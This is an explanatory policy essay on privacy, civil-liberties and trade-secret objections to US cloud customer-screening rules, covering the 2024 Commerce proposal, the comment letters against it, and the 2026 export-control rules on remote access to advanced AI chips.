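# Privacy, civil-liberties and trade-secret objections to cloud customer screening

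## What cloud customer screening collects, and who objects

Cloud customer screening means checking who rents computing power over the internet and whether a provider may serve them. Banks have long done something similar under the name "know your customer", or KYC. Since 2021, US administrations of both parties have tried to extend the practice to cloud computing, at first to catch hackers and later also to learn who trains large AI models. Privacy groups and trade associations have objected on several grounds. The strength of each objection depends largely on which data a rule covers and what the provider must do with them.

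### How companies rent compute

Compute is the processing power, usually banks of AI chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. A training run, the computation that produces a model, often takes weeks on thousands of chips. The data centers behind the most advanced models house tens of thousands of chips and cost so much to build that many developers rent capacity instead, as Heim, Fist and colleagues explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They rent it from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. US rules call this service "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS). The provider owns and maintains the machines, and the customer gets processing, storage or networking and installs whatever software it likes.

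A customer rents chips by opening an account, giving contact details and a means of payment, and choosing a type and number of chips. The provider's software then assigns machines to the customer's jobs and logs who used what, and for how long, for billing. Some customers instead buy from a reseller, a firm that holds its own account with the provider and sells on part of the capacity. In that case, the provider may know only the reseller.

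Governments want to know more about cloud customers partly because of resellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the proposed rule that drew most of the objections below, sets out the US Commerce Department's concerns. Foreign hackers had rented American servers to steal data, spy and threaten critical infrastructure, then moved quickly to other rented servers. If a foreign reseller had not recorded who its customers were, investigators could not get their names even with a court order. The department also feared that such hackers would rent enough chips to train AI models that automate their attacks.

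Export control has since become another reason to screen cloud customers. A company barred from buying advanced American chips can still use them remotely through a data center in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that a rule in force since November 2026 is meant to close that route.

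*Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, traces cloud customer screening to rules that US banks have followed since 2003. Under a written customer identification program, each bank obtains a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account, and keeps them for five years after the account closes. The 2024 proposal would create a similar program for cloud providers. Its minimum list leaves out the date of birth and national identification number, and the retention period is two years. But it adds a running record of when and from which internet address the customer connects.

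### One customer's data

Kadaka Labs is an invented company of fifteen people in Tallinn, Estonia, that rents 4,000 AI chips from a US cloud provider for sixty days to train a language model. Two founders own 45 and 40 percent of it. In US terms, Kadaka is a foreign person, meaning anyone other than a US person (broadly, US citizens, permanent residents and US entities). The table follows Kadaka's data from sign-up to a government report, using the fields in the 2024 proposal and Heim and colleagues' survey of providers' records.

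| Stage | Records about Kadaka | Who holds them without a screening rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Company name, address, email, telephone, payment details | The provider, for the most part |
| Sign-up | Founders' names and addresses, with proof of identity | Some providers |
| Use | Internet address, date and time of each connection | The provider |
| Use | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The provider, for billing |
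| Use | Power draw, traffic between machines, load on each chip | The provider, for maintenance (chip load only at some) |
| Use | Code, training data, model settings | Kadaka |
| Report | Size and dates of the training run | Kadaka; the provider can estimate the size |
| Report | Training practices, protection of the finished model, past security breaches | Kadaka |

The founders appear because the proposal also covers beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own at least 25 percent of a customer or exercise substantial control over it. Names, addresses, payment details and the record of connections are roughly what lawyers call subscriber information, as distinct from the content a customer stores. Providers already gather much of it. Companies that answered an earlier consultation told the department that providers did not all collect the same data, but normally required an email address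 and a means of payment. For a customer like Kadaka, screening would mostly add a file on its owners and checks on the information it had entered in the form.

The records that arise during use tell more than they seem to. Suppose each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixty days are about 5.2 million seconds, so 4,000 chips could perform at most

4,000 × 10¹⁵ × 5.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

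The provider can use its billing records to calculate the most computation Kadaka could have used, without looking at any code. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. The figure sets an upper limit on the size of any model Kadaka could have trained there. The actual amount will be lower, because chips sit idle some of the time and Kadaka may have split the capacity among several jobs.

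Maintenance data can help a cloud provider guess what a customer is running. A large training run tends to load the chips steadily, produces regular traffic between machines and exchanges little data with the outside internet. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software trained on such readings, from a collection of over 3,000 jobs, distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. They add that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few hardware setups, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

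The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) described a narrower view, telling the department that a provider can normally see only the amount of compute and the type of infrastructure in use. This conflicts with Heim and colleagues' account less than it appears to, because SIIA was writing about what providers know of a customer's model, its capabilities and training methods, which power readings do not reveal. Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six commercial providers, are probably more reliable on maintenance data.

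A report to the government would go well beyond this. If Kadaka's run met the technical conditions, which the department left to later rules, the provider would have fifteen days to file. The report would repeat the identity, payment and connection records and add the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, and the model of chip. It would also describe how Kadaka protects its model weights (the numerical parameters that make up the finished model) and any breach in the past four years that had exposed weights or source code. The provider would have to ask Kadaka for most of this security information.

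### Collecting, keeping, reporting and handing over

Arguments about screening often run together four things that a provider can do with such records.

A provider *collects* data when it asks Kadaka's founders for their passports, or when its servers log a connection. It *keeps* data when it stores them for later: a provider that checked the passports and deleted the scans the same afternoon would have collected them without keeping them. It *reports* when it sends data to a government unasked, because a rule requires notice of every transaction of a certain kind. And it *hands over* data when officials demand the records of a particular account through legal process, which means a subpoena, a court order or a warrant. (A provider may also refuse to serve Kadaka, but that is a decision about service and can follow from any of the four.)

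Before a provider hands over anything about Kadaka, an official has to take an interest in this customer and use a legal power to pursue it. Under a reporting rule, the drafters decide in advance that every customer who fits a description deserves attention, so Kadaka can be reported even if no one suspects Kadaka of anything.

US law also treats collecting and keeping customer records differently from reporting them. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024), a Washington group that works on electronic privacy, argued that the proposal's reporting duty would break the Stored Communications Act, the federal statute that protects customer records held by online services. CDT raised privacy concerns about the duty to collect and keep records, but did not argue that it would be unlawful.

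The acts also depend on one another, since a provider cannot hand over what it never collected or has already deleted. The department complained about resellers because legal process led to firms with no names on file. A duty to collect and keep records therefore partly serves to make later demands productive, even where the rule requires no report. The retention period determines how long such demands can succeed. The proposal would require records to be kept for two years after an account is closed or last used, so Kadaka's sixty-day rental would leave its founders' details on file for more than two years.

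Supporters of screening propose similar limits. Heim and colleagues would often have providers keep records internally and release them only under existing legal powers. Providers would report without being asked in cases such as a very large training run.

### The case for screening and the objections to it

The case for screening cloud customers rests on the amount of hardware needed to train the most advanced models. Few customers can use that much, so a rule could apply above a threshold of compute and leave individuals and small firms alone. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed such a rule in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Above the threshold, providers would verify customers and their beneficial owners, keep records, and report cases that fit a high-risk profile set by the government. Sanctions and export controls are hard to enforce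 if the seller does not know the buyer, and records of who trained a model give investigators somewhere to start after an accident or an attack. Cutting off one customer is also more targeted than banning chip sales to a whole country. Airlines and banks already check identities and keep records for public purposes, and cloud providers hold much of the necessary data. Heim and colleagues accept that reporting duties have to be weighed against the risk of misuse and government overreach.

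Civil-liberties groups object mainly because of personal privacy and surveillance. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, pointed out in its 2021 *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* that a rule about foreigners affects everyone, because a provider can identify foreign customers only by making domestic ones prove that they are not foreign. CDT reasoned that a driver's license would not be sufficient proof, since foreign visitors can get one, so customers would need a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate. Providers that expect audits would tend to keep copies of these documents, including those of journalists and dissidents. Both organizations warned that the stored documents would attract the hackers the rule was meant to stop. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing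 KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) described the identity checks as a threat to free speech online.

European institutions are likely to raise the same objection. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and Heim and colleagues expect similar challenges if US providers must collect information on customers in the EU. In Kadaka's case, these concerns apply to data about the founders and engineers, because European data-protection law protects individuals and places fewer limits on data about companies.

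Kadaka would object on trade-secret grounds. A competitor could estimate from the size and dates of a training run roughly how large a model is coming and when, and a thief could use the security section of a report. SIIA wrote that customers regard details of their models and training as extremely sensitive, and that providers would have to submit information their customers were unlikely to give them. Trade associations are the main objectors, and their members have a commercial stake because customers who dislike the rule can move to a foreign provider. In CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), several associations warned that reporting on AI models would undermine trust in American providers. The i2Coalition, which filed *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), consists mostly of small and medium-sized infrastructure companies. Microsoft, which both rents out compute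 and develops AI, complained more about the volume and usefulness of the data than about secrecy. It asked the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", as Friedman reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (2024).

In their letters, industry and think tanks repeatedly questioned whether screening would be useful. ITIF expected the worst actors to use stolen payment details, hide behind shell companies or buy verified accounts on the black market. This concern weakens the justification for every intrusion, though it is not itself an objection about rights. Honest customers like Kadaka would give up their data while the intended targets evaded screening.

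Another objection is that the rule would set a precedent. Governments with fewer safeguards could copy it, or the same government could widen it. In its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and human-rights groups, disputed the premise that cybersecurity requires governments to mandate the collection and disclosure of personal information. It said the proposal "sends the wrong message" about how to secure a free and open internet, and feared harm to civil society organizations and marginalized people around the world. Heim and colleagues already recommend widening the checks from foreign customers to domestic ones who use compute at the scale of the most advanced models.

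## The 2024 Commerce Department proposal and the letters against it

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to carry out two executive orders. Donald Trump's Executive Order 13984, signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, directed the department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, on artificial intelligence, added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models and extended the identity checks to customers of foreign resellers. Commerce took comments until 29 April 2024. Seven of the letters it received show what privacy groups and industry objected to in the draft, and where they disagreed with each other.

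### What Commerce proposed

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the draft, set out the identity program for foreign customers in section 7.302. Providers would record each customer's name, contact and payment details, the places from which the customer would use the service, and a log of connections. They would keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Commerce chose this period so that investigators could still get the records if they later came to suspect the account.

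The provider would also need procedures to decide whether each potential customer, and each of its beneficial owners, was a US person. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the rest of the rule would not apply to the account.

Under Section 7.308, a provider would have to report any transaction it knew of that "results or could result" in a foreign person training a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Biden's order required the report to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Commerce added details of the run and of the customer's security. After the first report, the department could ask for more information about any activity or risk that raised national security concerns, and the provider would have fifteen days to answer.

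### Who wrote, and what they asked for

CDT (2024) and the Consumer Choice Center wrote on behalf of users, and the Global Network Initiative wrote on behalf of the companies and human-rights groups that belong to it. Four letters came from industry: one each from CCIA (*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, 2024), SIIA (2024) and the i2Coalition, and a joint letter from eleven associations, which CCIA (2024) posted.

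| Letter | Request or complaint on identity checks | Request or complaint on AI training reports |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Say which evidence is enough; destroy Americans' documents after the check; keep less data on foreigners, for less time | Drop them, or limit them to providers outside the Stored Communications Act |
| Global Network Initiative | Avoid harm to civil society; large stores of personal data conflict with privacy rights | They conflict with the Stored Communications Act |
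| Consumer Choice Center | Rewrite the rule to remove the risk to domestic users | Notifying officials without a court order is unconstitutional |
| CCIA | Rely mainly on programs that detect abuse | They would damage trust in US providers |
| SIIA | Replace with abuse prevention | Put them in a separate rule, with criteria that providers can observe |
| i2Coalition | Withdraw the rule, or accept simple signs that a customer is American | Wait for public comment on the technical criteria; let providers rely on customers' word |
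| Joint letter | Put more weight on abuse prevention | Put them in a separate rule, perhaps limited to countries of concern |

The four industry letters are not independent of one another, because CCIA, SIIA and the i2Coalition signed the joint letter as well as their own. The US Chamber of Commerce and trade bodies from Japan and Germany also signed the joint letter.

The groups that wrote on behalf of users disagreed about whom to protect. The Consumer Choice Center wrote mostly about Americans, and its main request would do little for the founders of Kadaka Labs in Tallinn. CDT thought foreigners faced the greater privacy risk, because providers would have to keep foreigners' data. The trade associations discussed foreigners largely as customers who might leave for a non-US provider.

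The industry's preferred substitute, a program that detects abuse, also reduces customers' privacy because it works by monitoring account activity. Commerce had offered to exempt providers that ran such a program from the identity rules, and would count voluntary cooperation with law enforcement in their favor. The Consumer Choice Center objected that this would reward companies for giving customer information to the authorities.

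None of the seven letters endorsed the draft, though CDT, CCIA and SIIA supported the goal of stopping foreign hackers. Screening had more support in an earlier consultation, which Commerce opened in September 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security received 21 comments and reported that commenters generally favored verifying all prospective customers, although some doubted that it would work. Many wanted providers to keep records, and some wanted no exemptions.

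One supporter, the Motion Picture Association, argued in 2022 for a definition broad enough to cover web hosting, domain registration, online advertising and payment processing, according to the i2Coalition. Film studios would have uses for a record of who runs each website that are unrelated to cyberattacks. The association's comment gives some support to the fear that a screening rule, once in place, would attract requests to widen it.

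### Whether a provider must check everyone

Several of the 2024 letters repeated ITIF's 2021 point that a provider can identify foreigners only by checking everyone. The i2Coalition, CCIA and the Consumer Choice Center all concluded that a rule about foreign hackers would make Americans hand over personal details to rent a server.

Commerce was inconsistent about how providers should treat US customers. In the explanatory preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that providers would collect the minimum data from all prospective customers but would not have to verify US persons. In the rule itself, it required the minimum data only from foreigners, but told providers to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone claiming to be a US person.

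If a teacher in Ohio rented a small server for a family website and said she was American, the draft rule would require the provider to take reasonable steps to find out who she was before treating her account as exempt. The critics are therefore right that the rule would reach Americans at sign-up. But it would not require the provider to report her to the government, or to keep a file on her once it had confirmed that she was American.

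Critics overstated the documents a customer would need. CDT ruled out driver's licenses because it assumed that only citizens and permanent residents count as US persons. But Commerce's definition also included "any person located in the United States", so a French student in Chicago would count. A provider could therefore ask where a customer was instead of what citizenship they held, and a driver's license or billing address would be some evidence of location. The proposal also allowed providers to verify customers without documents.

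A demand for a passport would mainly affect Americans abroad. A reporter who signs up from Istanbul is not located in the United States, so she would have to prove that she is a citizen or permanent resident to qualify as a U.S. person. CDT's argument about documents therefore holds for American journalists, dissidents and business travelers overseas.

American companies would face questions about their ownership too. If an investor in Paris owns 30 percent of a startup in Denver, the startup's account falls under the rule. The provider can find this out only by asking, which providers rarely do now, according to the i2Coalition.

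The penalties would push providers to ask customers for more information, since Commerce did not say which checks would be enough. A violation could bring a fine of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and a willful one could bring up to twenty years in prison. The i2Coalition suggested that an American internet address should be enough for larger business services. This would spare many Americans further checks, but it would also let through foreign hackers who connect through American machines. The same i2Coalition letter describes such disguises as readily available.

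Commerce had anticipated part of the problem, asking the public whether the customer data on its list would let providers tell foreign customers from others, and whether providers should have to delete Americans' data securely. But the i2Coalition pointed out that Commerce's cost estimate assumed only 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year for each provider. That range is far too low if large web hosts have to check everyone who signs up, though it is plausible if providers check a small share of their customers.

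CCIA and the i2Coalition also argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Both executive orders rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate transactions involving foreign interests during a declared emergency. CCIA contended that a rule making providers examine sales between two Americans goes beyond that authority. Commerce could reply that it cannot regulate sales to foreigners unless providers ask who the buyer is, and that the draft no longer applied to Americans once a provider had identified them. That reply supports a brief check at sign-up better than it supports storing copies of Americans' passports.

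### Stored files and the people in them

The danger to dissidents is clearest with resellers. Suppose an activist rents a server from a reseller in her own country. Under the draft, a US provider could supply a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own identity program, so her reseller would have to record her name, address and connections. CCIA warned that some foreign governments might be able to demand such records, and that the duty to keep them would apply even to servers outside the United States.

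The anonymous resale that frustrates American investigators can also hide an activist from her own police. Once her reseller keeps a file on her, any government that can compel the reseller to produce it can get it. The draft limited the sharing of records with third parties but made an exception for lawful access, and local law might well require the reseller to hand the file over.

The i2Coalition was also concerned about people under repressive governments who use virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt internet traffic and route it through another machine. A provider that could not verify these users might have to refuse them. It was unclear whether the rule would cover VPNs. The definition required that customers be able to run software of their choosing, which VPN users generally cannot do on the provider's servers. But Commerce stated in the preamble that it meant to include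 "proxy services", a term that could cover VPNs. The i2Coalition also claimed that the rule would cover an online folder of family photographs, which is harder to reconcile with the definition. CDT, CCIA and the i2Coalition all reasoned from how the rule would operate, and none cited a case in which a comparable customer file had exposed a journalist or dissident.

The risk of theft depends on what a provider stores. Commerce would have accepted either a copy or a description of an identity document. A provider could look at a founder's Estonian passport, record that it had done so and delete the scan, though it might keep a copy for fear of audits. Deleting the scans would remove the material most useful to identity thieves, but the provider would still have to keep a foreign customer's name, home address, payment details and connection log.

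Commerce's proposal would require providers to protect these records, with encryption for example, and to restrict access to employees who needed it. The quality of protection would vary among what could be many firms. Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 providers, but the i2Coalition thought a census category of over 17,000 firms fit the definition better. It added that providers would have to hire outside companies to verify documents, so more companies would hold copies. CCIA noted that the Justice Department was then trying to keep Americans' sensitive data away from hostile governments, while Commerce would be creating new collections of data that those governments could steal.

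Neither side had good evidence on whether the files would help catch enough attackers to justify these risks. The industry letters relied on a September 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president. The committee concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers and warned that they could enlarge the market for stolen identities. In a passage the i2Coalition quoted, the committee also acknowledged that no one had briefed it on "any rigorous studies" of how to separate domestic from foreign abusers. Commerce admitted that it lacked the data to calculate the rule's benefits.

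The committee's view is stronger evidence than a trade association's prediction, and it weakens the case for keeping files on every small foreign customer. It is less relevant to the few customers who rent enough chips to train a large model. SIIA observed that no one had done a comparable study of the AI reports.

### The reports on AI training

Critics claimed that unprompted reports would violate the Stored Communications Act. They also complained that section 7.308 was too broad and required information that providers did not have.

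The reporting requirement was broad because each of its conditions was only a possibility. A provider would report a transaction that "could result" in a model with "potential capabilities" that "could be used" in a cyberattack. Commerce's examples of malicious uses included tricking people into giving up information and spreading disinformation. CDT concluded that almost any model able to generate text or images would qualify, and that coding assistants already did. SIIA added that nearly any purchase of compute could at some point lead to training. It also worried that the rule would cover fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with relatively little further training.

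Commerce planned to narrow the definition by publishing technical conditions, possibly including a minimum amount of compute, that would determine which models counted. A high enough minimum would exclude nearly everyone. The i2Coalition objected that Commerce meant to issue the conditions as "interpretive rules", which agencies can adopt without public comment. In April 2024, then, no one could tell whether section 7.308 would apply to a handful of training runs or to thousands, and Commerce would have been able to lower the minimum later without consulting anyone. The complaint about breadth is therefore fair, although a published threshold could have answered most of it.

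How much a provider knows about a training run depends on the arrangement. In one of Commerce's examples, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model with known specifications. In another, the American company trains the model on the customer's behalf. In both cases, the provider would know a good deal. A customer like Kadaka, which rents chips and brings its own software, reveals much less. According to the joint letter, providers do not readily have information on such a customer's training or security practices.

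The provider would have to certify that the report was "true, correct, and complete", with penalties for false statements, although it could not independently check what Kadaka told it about security. SIIA added that providers would have to renegotiate existing contracts to get such information.

The i2Coalition went further, stating that providers have no means to monitor what customers run. Yet in the same letter it praised providers for catching abuse by automatically comparing an account's activity with its past behavior. Both statements can be true if this analysis shows how a customer uses the machines but not what its model is learning. In that case, the complaint is weak for the size and dates of a training run, which a provider can partly work out from usage, but strong for training methods and security history. Biden's order did not specifically require those last two items, so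 Commerce could have dropped them without a new presidential order.

### What became of the proposal

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. A presidential notice published in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) mentions the revocation and still lists Executive Order 13984 among the steps taken under the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks.

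The revocation removed the order that had called for section 7.308 and had given the most explicit basis for the duties concerning foreign resellers, although Trump's 2021 order does mention people who sublease cloud services. The identity program rests on that 2021 order, so Commerce could drop the AI reports and still finish the rest. That would in effect separate the two parts, as SIIA and the joint letter had asked.

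Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule. The AGORA database of AI laws and policies lists it as proposed but not enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2026), by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarizes Commerce's more recent regulatory agenda. The proposal is not in the summary's lists of rules that Commerce expects to issue within a year, is still developing, has completed or has withdrawn.

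The summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so the omission does not prove that Commerce has abandoned the proposal. But the lists include other Commerce rules on foreign threats to American technology, among them one on data centers, so the proposal's absence makes it less likely that it is close to completion. As of December 2026 the proposal seems dormant. Providers have no duty under it to identify Kadaka's founders or report its training run, but the 2021 order would still allow Commerce to finish the identity rules.

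## The November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips

While the 2024 proposal stalled, Commerce turned to export controls. An interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts sales of advanced AI chips to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of compute to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Chip sellers and data centers therefore need to know where the companies renting the chips are headquartered. The rule is "interim final" because Commerce put it into force before taking comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

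### How a chip sale comes to depend on the data center's customers

US export rules apply to goods, software and technology that leave the country or change hands abroad. In 2009 and again in 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. A foreign data center could therefore serve companies in places where shipping the same chips would have required a license, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

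The new rule narrows that position by regulating the chips inside the data center. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a license if it has "knowledge" that covered chips will go to a data center providing more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. That group is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Iran and North Korea.

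The requirement also covers later changes in use. Suppose chips are bought for a data center in Poland to serve European banks, and two years later the operator rents them to a company in Shanghai. If the rental takes the data center over the threshold, the operator needs a license, even if it was not a party to the original sale. An operator therefore has to keep track of its customers for as long as it has the chips.

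The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), describes overseas data centers that serve companies from the embargoed countries, whereas Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the restrictions apply to data centers in those countries. Data centers in the United States appear to fall outside the new license requirement, because their chips have not been exported, even if a Shanghai company rents chips in Virginia.

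### The threshold in chips

TPP measures a chip's peak speed. It multiplies the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

760 H100s running at full speed for sixty days could perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the maximum for Kadaka Labs' 4,000 chips. The threshold is thus well below the largest training runs but far above what most small businesses rent. Because the threshold is fixed, fewer chips are needed to reach it as chips get faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them would reach the threshold.

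The count seems to cover all customers from the listed countries together. Ten Chinese companies that each rented 80 H100s from the same data center would together use 800 and exceed the limit, though none would come close alone. Wiley describes compute provided to "an entity", which could suggest a separate count for each customer. But the Bureau's summary refers to "companies", and Morrison Foerster describes an aggregate for the data center, so a combined total is more likely. A combined total is worse for privacy because an operator cannot ignore small customers if their combined use might exceed the limit.

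Operators also have to add up the compute at "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Three linked sites that each rent 300 H100s to Chinese companies would together exceed the threshold. A provider with sites in several countries may therefore have to combine customer records that it now keeps separate. The firm suggests that such providers consider serving companies from the listed countries on separate compute. To do that, they would first have to sort their customers by headquarters location.

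Many people who would have had to identify themselves under the 2024 proposal can still rent a server without doing so under this rule. A family website or an activist's server normally runs on ordinary processors, which the rule does not cover. A data center with fewer than 760 H100s and no linked sites cannot reach the threshold, whoever its customers are. The license test concerns companies, so a single chip that a student rents in her own name does not count toward the total.

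### What operators must collect, keep and report

The news aggregator V³ Aware called the measure an "end-user ID rule", which makes it sound like the 2024 proposal. According to its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including finding out whether anyone from the listed countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. The summary lists no personal details to collect and no duty to log customers' connections.

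Earlier guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security gives a better idea of what due diligence involves. It lists warning signs and recommended checks for sellers of advanced chips. According to Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, the checks include reviewing a customer's date of incorporation and ownership structure, and getting a signed certification from the end user. To check Kadaka, an operator might need its company registration, head office address and list of shareholders. The list would name the two founders, but their passports and home addresses would add little.

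The 2024 proposal's ownership check generally started at 25 percent, but the Bureau's new summary refers to "any" ownership, with no minimum. If an investor in Shanghai held the remaining 15 percent of Kadaka, the operator would be expected to find that out. Kadaka's use of chips would still not count toward the threshold, because the company would be headquartered in Estonia and have no Chinese parent.

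The rule also gives operators a reason to ask what customers do with the chips, because it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. An operator that relies on this exemption for a Chinese retailer needs some evidence that the retailer is running a recommender and not training a language model. A signed statement from the customer would reveal less than monitoring its workload but would be easier to falsify.

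Export regulations generally require companies to keep transaction records for five years, while the 2024 proposal called for two years after an account closes. The longer period matters less for privacy if the records contain only a company's registration and ownership.

The summary mentions no routine report to the government on a data center's customers, though Commerce would learn about some of them through license applications. The rule adds a license requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts shipments to US-headquartered firms there. Morrison Foerster explains that, as a condition of this exemption, the exporter or other party transferring the chips must file reports. Unlike the reports in the 2024 proposal, these don't cover AI training.

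Customer information may also pass between companies. A chip seller has to assess whether a data center will exceed the threshold, but the data center knows far more about its customers than the seller does. If the data center handed over a customer list, the seller would learn which AI developers were renting compute and perhaps how much. A certificate stating that companies from the listed countries would use less than 12,000,000 TPP in total would reveal much less, but the seller would have to decide whether it could rely on the certificate.

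### Whether operators will check everyone

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. An operator therefore cannot protect itself by never asking where its customers are based. Under the Bureau's earlier guidance, as summarized by Wiley, being unable to determine where a customer or its parent is headquartered is itself a warning sign.

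Lawyers were recommending broad customer checks before the November rule. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance on an existing license requirement for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in the listed countries or with ultimate parents there. In response, Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) advised exporters to analyze their customers' ultimate beneficial ownership, wherever those customers operated. An article on the legal-news site Mondaq recommended procedures to identify a customer's parent and headquarters before shipment. Both addressed companies that sell chips, but the new rule gives data centers similar reasons to check the companies that rent their chips.

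Existing customers also face scrutiny. Data centers that were already providing significant compute to companies from the listed countries must obtain a license by 17 February 2027, ninety days after 19 November, to continue. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes contestable assertions about whether some earlier arrangements were legal, which gives operators another reason to review old accounts.

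Large operators will therefore probably ask all business customers for their headquarters and ultimate parent. They have much less reason to demand passports from everyone, because a passport shows a person's nationality, not where a company is based. Resellers are harder to deal with because the threshold covers compute provided "to or for" companies from the listed countries. An operator that rents 1,000 H100s to a reseller in Dubai would therefore want to know where the reseller's customers are based.

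An operator could limit the checks by capping the capacity available to customers it had not identified. If it had 10,000 H100s and no known customers from the listed countries, it could rent out up to 750 of the chips without asking where customers were headquartered. Even if every unidentified customer were Chinese, the total would stay below the threshold. The Bureau might not accept this as "robust due diligence", and other export controls and sanctions would still apply.

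### Customer lists for chips sold to China

Commerce had already adopted more intrusive screening conditions in January 2026, for a narrower group of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to users in China and Macau. The chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and meet a limit on memory speed.

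An exporter that wants this treatment must obtain a description of the buyer's customer-screening procedures and submit it to the Bureau. The procedures must keep out military users, weapons programs and companies on US restricted lists. The exporter must also give the Bureau a list of intended remote users that are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

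If the buyer is a Chinese cloud provider, that list could include nearly all the customers it plans to serve with the chips. The list has no minimum amount of compute, so a startup renting eight H200s would appear alongside a company renting thousands. The wording does not limit users "located in" these places to companies and could therefore include individuals. The Bureau would receive their names before they had used the chips and without suspecting any of them.

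The exporter must also verify that cloud providers and their customers will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the license application, unless the Bureau authorizes the transfer. To give that assurance, a provider would need to know something about what its customers plan to do with their finished models. The condition is also hard to reconcile with publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do.

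| | 2024 proposal (never in force) | January 2026 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Foreign customers of US cloud providers | Remote users of certain chips sold to China or Macau | Companies from listed countries that use foreign data centers |
| Minimum compute | None for identity checks | None | More than 12,000,000 TPP in total |
| Customer information | Identity, payment and connection records | Names of remote users; screening procedures | Headquarters, parent company and other ownership |
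| Routine disclosure to Commerce | Reports on certain AI training runs | User list with the license application | License application above the threshold |

Screening duties can also come from individual agreements. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) observed that the Trump administration had applied many of the customer-screening conditions in the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule through bilateral or case-by-case arrangements. That rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but Commerce never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Privacy groups have less opportunity to challenge terms that officials negotiate with one company or government than terms in a published draft.

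### Reactions, and Microsoft's call for more screening

Early reactions to the November rule have mostly concerned trade and national security. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as a way to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands. Morrison Foerster urged companies to consider commenting on the threshold and how to add up linked data centers. No privacy or civil-liberties group appears to have objected publicly by early December 2026.

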